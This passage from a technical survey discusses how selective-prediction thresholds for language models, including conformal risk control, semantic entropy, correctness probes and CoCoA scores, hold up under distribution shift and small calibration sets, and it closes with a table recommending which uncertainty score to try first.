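All of these guarantees fail if the system receives a different mix of questions from the one in the calibration data. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured the effect on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They used the Clopper–Pearson bound to set a threshold for an error rate of at most 10% on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3 4B, 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for Gemma 3 4B.

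Even with no change in the mix, the measured error rate exceeded 10% in 9 to 11% of trials, about twice the intended 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, but the Clopper–Pearson bound already accounts for sample size. More likely causes are that they searched 100 thresholds without correcting for multiple comparisons and that error rates measured on a test set are noisy.

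Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced the violations to zero for Qwen and Llama and to 11% for Gemma. This works only if the program can identify a new question's difficulty level. It also reduces the share of questions answered. A stricter version, whose guarantee holds for all difficulty levels at once, lowered that share from 85% to 48% for Qwen.

Changing the prompt can make a threshold as unreliable as changing the questions can. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen with an ordinary prompt, then asked the model to reason step by step. The error rate among the answers shown was 20.3%, twice the limit. Setting a new threshold based on answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. Switching to more formal wording did not make the threshold less reliable.

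The guarantee can also fail when the calibration data come from a different model than the one in use. *Conformal factuality* deletes doubtful claims from a text until the rest meets a factuality target. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that texts by Qwen3 4B could fall below the target when the calibration claims came from GPT-4, especially at strict targets.

Operators have to monitor for such changes after launch. If an operator labels 200 randomly chosen answers a month and raises an alarm at 16 errors, a true error rate of 5% sets off a false alarm in fewer than 5% of months. A rate of 10% sets off the alarm in about 86% of months. The operator can also track the share of questions answered, which requires no labels and can give an earlier warning. In the test with the reasoning prompt, this share dropped from 87% to 67% before any recalibration. But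 it can stay level while errors rise, so the labels are still needed.

Recalibration needs fairly few labels. When Salem and colleagues set a new threshold for Llama on ARC-Challenge, 25 labelled questions were too few to support one. The model answered 28% of questions when the threshold was set with 50 labelled questions, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests methods that continually adjust the threshold during use, on streams of 30,000 questions that switch between two trivia datasets.

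### Wrong answers that no threshold removes

A threshold can't separate right and wrong answers that share the best possible score, even with more calibration data. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have a semantic entropy of exactly 0, and 48 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that allows any answers accepts all 400, with an error rate of 12%. Meeting a 5% target would require a second score to separate the tied answers.

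*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the greedy output and all 15 samples give the same wrong answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the shared answer was wrong for nearly half of the questions on which all samples agreed.

Phillips and colleagues tested whether a correctness probe could separate these answers. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions rewritten to need a free-form answer). Four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answered each question once at a temperature of 0.1, and a language model judged the answers. The researchers computed discrete semantic entropy from ten more samples per question at temperature 1. For each model and dataset, they used 700 questions for training, 150 for setting thresholds and 150 for testing.

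The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. A second logistic regression combined the probe's output with one of the other scores. The score that Phillips and colleagues call "Sequence NLL" is the mean per token, so their results say nothing about the raw sum. These are the AUROCs:

| Dataset and model | Mean NLL | Semantic entropy | Probe | Semantic entropy + probe |
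|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.664 | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B | 0.632 | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 4B | 0.504 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| TriviaQA, Ministral 8B | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| BioASQ, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.656 | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
| BioASQ, Qwen3 4B | 0.663 | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
| BioASQ, Gemma 3 4B | 0.647 | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
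| BioASQ, Ministral 8B | 0.681 | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| MedicalQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.690 | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| MedicalQA, Qwen3 4B | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| MedicalQA, Gemma 3 4B | 0.635 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| MedicalQA, Ministral 8B | 0.551 | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy performed better than the probe for Llama but worse for Qwen. Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of about 0, but the probe gave them different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. With only 150 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02 to 0.06, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be noise.

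Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps, with semantic entropy on MedicalQA as the clearest exception. Their results support this for mean NLL, where adding the probe raised AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. For semantic entropy, it raised AUROC in only five, though it improved the risk–coverage curve in seven.

The way Phillips and colleagues trained the combination may explain some of the losses. They fitted the second regression on the same 700 questions as the probe. A probe is more accurate on its training questions than on new ones, so the regression probably relied on it too much. For Ministral on MedicalQA, adding a probe with an AUROC of 0.569 lowered the score from 0.772 to 0.628, although a regression that ignored the probe would have kept the 0.772. They acknowledge the shared training data but call the resulting bias mild.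 Training the combination on questions not used to train the probe would avoid the problem.

### Target calibration error

Phillips and colleagues introduced target calibration error (TCE) to measure how closely the error rate at a chosen threshold matches the target on new questions. For each target error rate from 5% to 30%, they chose the most permissive threshold that met the target on the calibration questions. TCE is the average absolute gap between the target and the error rate on the test questions.

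Adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered TCE in five of the 12 combinations. TCE fell from 0.215 to 0.057 for Gemma on TriviaQA but rose from 0.197 to 0.389 for Qwen on BioASQ. Adding the probe to mean NLL lowered TCE in eight combinations.

TCE is limited as a measure of safety in two ways. It scores an error rate 3 points below the target the same as one 3 points above. When a threshold accepts no answers, the calculation uses the model's overall error rate, so a system that safely refuses everything can get one of the worst values. This is why most of the uncertainty scores had a TCE of 0.657 for Gemma on MedicalQA, where the model was wrong 83% of the time.

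The thresholds also had no margin for sampling error. If a threshold accepts 30 of the 150 calibration questions and one answer is wrong, the observed error rate is 3.3%, which meets a 5% target, but the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the true error rate is about 15%. Some of the gap between target and result therefore comes from the small calibration set and would shrink with more labels, whichever score the system used.

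### Combining scores without labels

A combination doesn't have to be trained. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply the uncertainty of the answer by its average dissimilarity to other samples:

combined score = u(answer) × average of (1 − similarity to each sample)

They tested base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Falcon families, using the most probable sample as the answer. Averaging their published prediction–rejection ratios (0 is random, 1 is perfect) over the three models gives:

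| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.453 | 0.430 | 0.164 |
| Sequence probability (raw) | 0.394 | 0.336 | 0.298 |
| Raw probability × dissimilarity | 0.513 | 0.653 | 0.353 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.582 | 0.613 | 0.366 |
| Length-normalised probability × dissimilarity | 0.610 | 0.670 | 0.377 |

Multiplying by dissimilarity improved the raw score most. For the length-normalised score, the gain was 0.06 on translation and 0.03 or less elsewhere, which may not justify the extra samples. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the method may require too much computation when a fast response is critical.

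The product also does little to detect self-consistent errors. If every sample repeats the wrong answer, the dissimilarity is close to 0, and so is the combined score, however improbable the answer's tokens were. Adding the two parts would let token probability distinguish between such answers, but Vashurin and colleagues found that a sum worked less well overall. An operator with a strict target could instead use token probability only to break ties among answers with zero entropy.

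A score that works well in one system can be nearly useless in another, so the choice should depend on coverage at the required error rate. With a 10% target error rate on ARC-Challenge, the Qwen model tested by Salem and colleagues answered 85% of questions using sequence probability and 5% using a linear probe. They attribute the gap to the probe's poor calibration, but wrong answers near the top of the probe's ranking are a likelier cause, since poor calibration doesn't affect a ranking.

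### Which score to try first

The table is for an operator who has a few hundred labelled answers for setting and checking the threshold. "Extra labels" means labels for training a selector. E marks a cell based on published experiments, and I marks a cell inferred from them.

| Access | Extra labels | Computing budget | Output | Score to try first | At a required error rate of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
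| Token probabilities | None | One output | Short answer | Sequence probability of the greedy answer; also test the length-normalised version (E) | Expect low coverage unless the model is already accurate (I) |
| Token probabilities | None | About ten samples | Short answer | Length-normalised probability × dissimilarity (E) | Check for wrong answers that every sample repeats (I) |
| Text only | None | About ten samples | Short answer | Discrete semantic entropy (E) | Feasible for some models, impossible if too many wrong answers have zero entropy (E) |
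| Text only | None | One output | Short answer | Stated confidence (I) | Consider sampling more answers first (I) |
| Hidden states and token probabilities | About 700, from similar questions | One output | Short answer | Probe combined with mean NLL (E) | Train the combination on questions the probe has not seen (I) |
| Token probabilities | None | One output | Worked mathematics | Raw sequence probability, compared with length alone (E) | Recalibrate if solutions become longer or shorter (I) |
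| Token probabilities | None | One output | Code | Minimum token probability (E) | Run tests on the accepted programs as well (I) |
| Text only | None | Five to ten extra programs, plus comparisons | Code | Functional entropy (E) | Run tests on the accepted programs as well (I) |
| Token probabilities | None | About ten samples | Translation | Length-normalised probability × dissimilarity (E) | First define which translations count as errors (I) |
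| Text only | None | One output, plus a rating of each claim | Long text | Stated confidence in each claim (E) | Calibrate on whole texts and make doubtful claims vaguer (I) |
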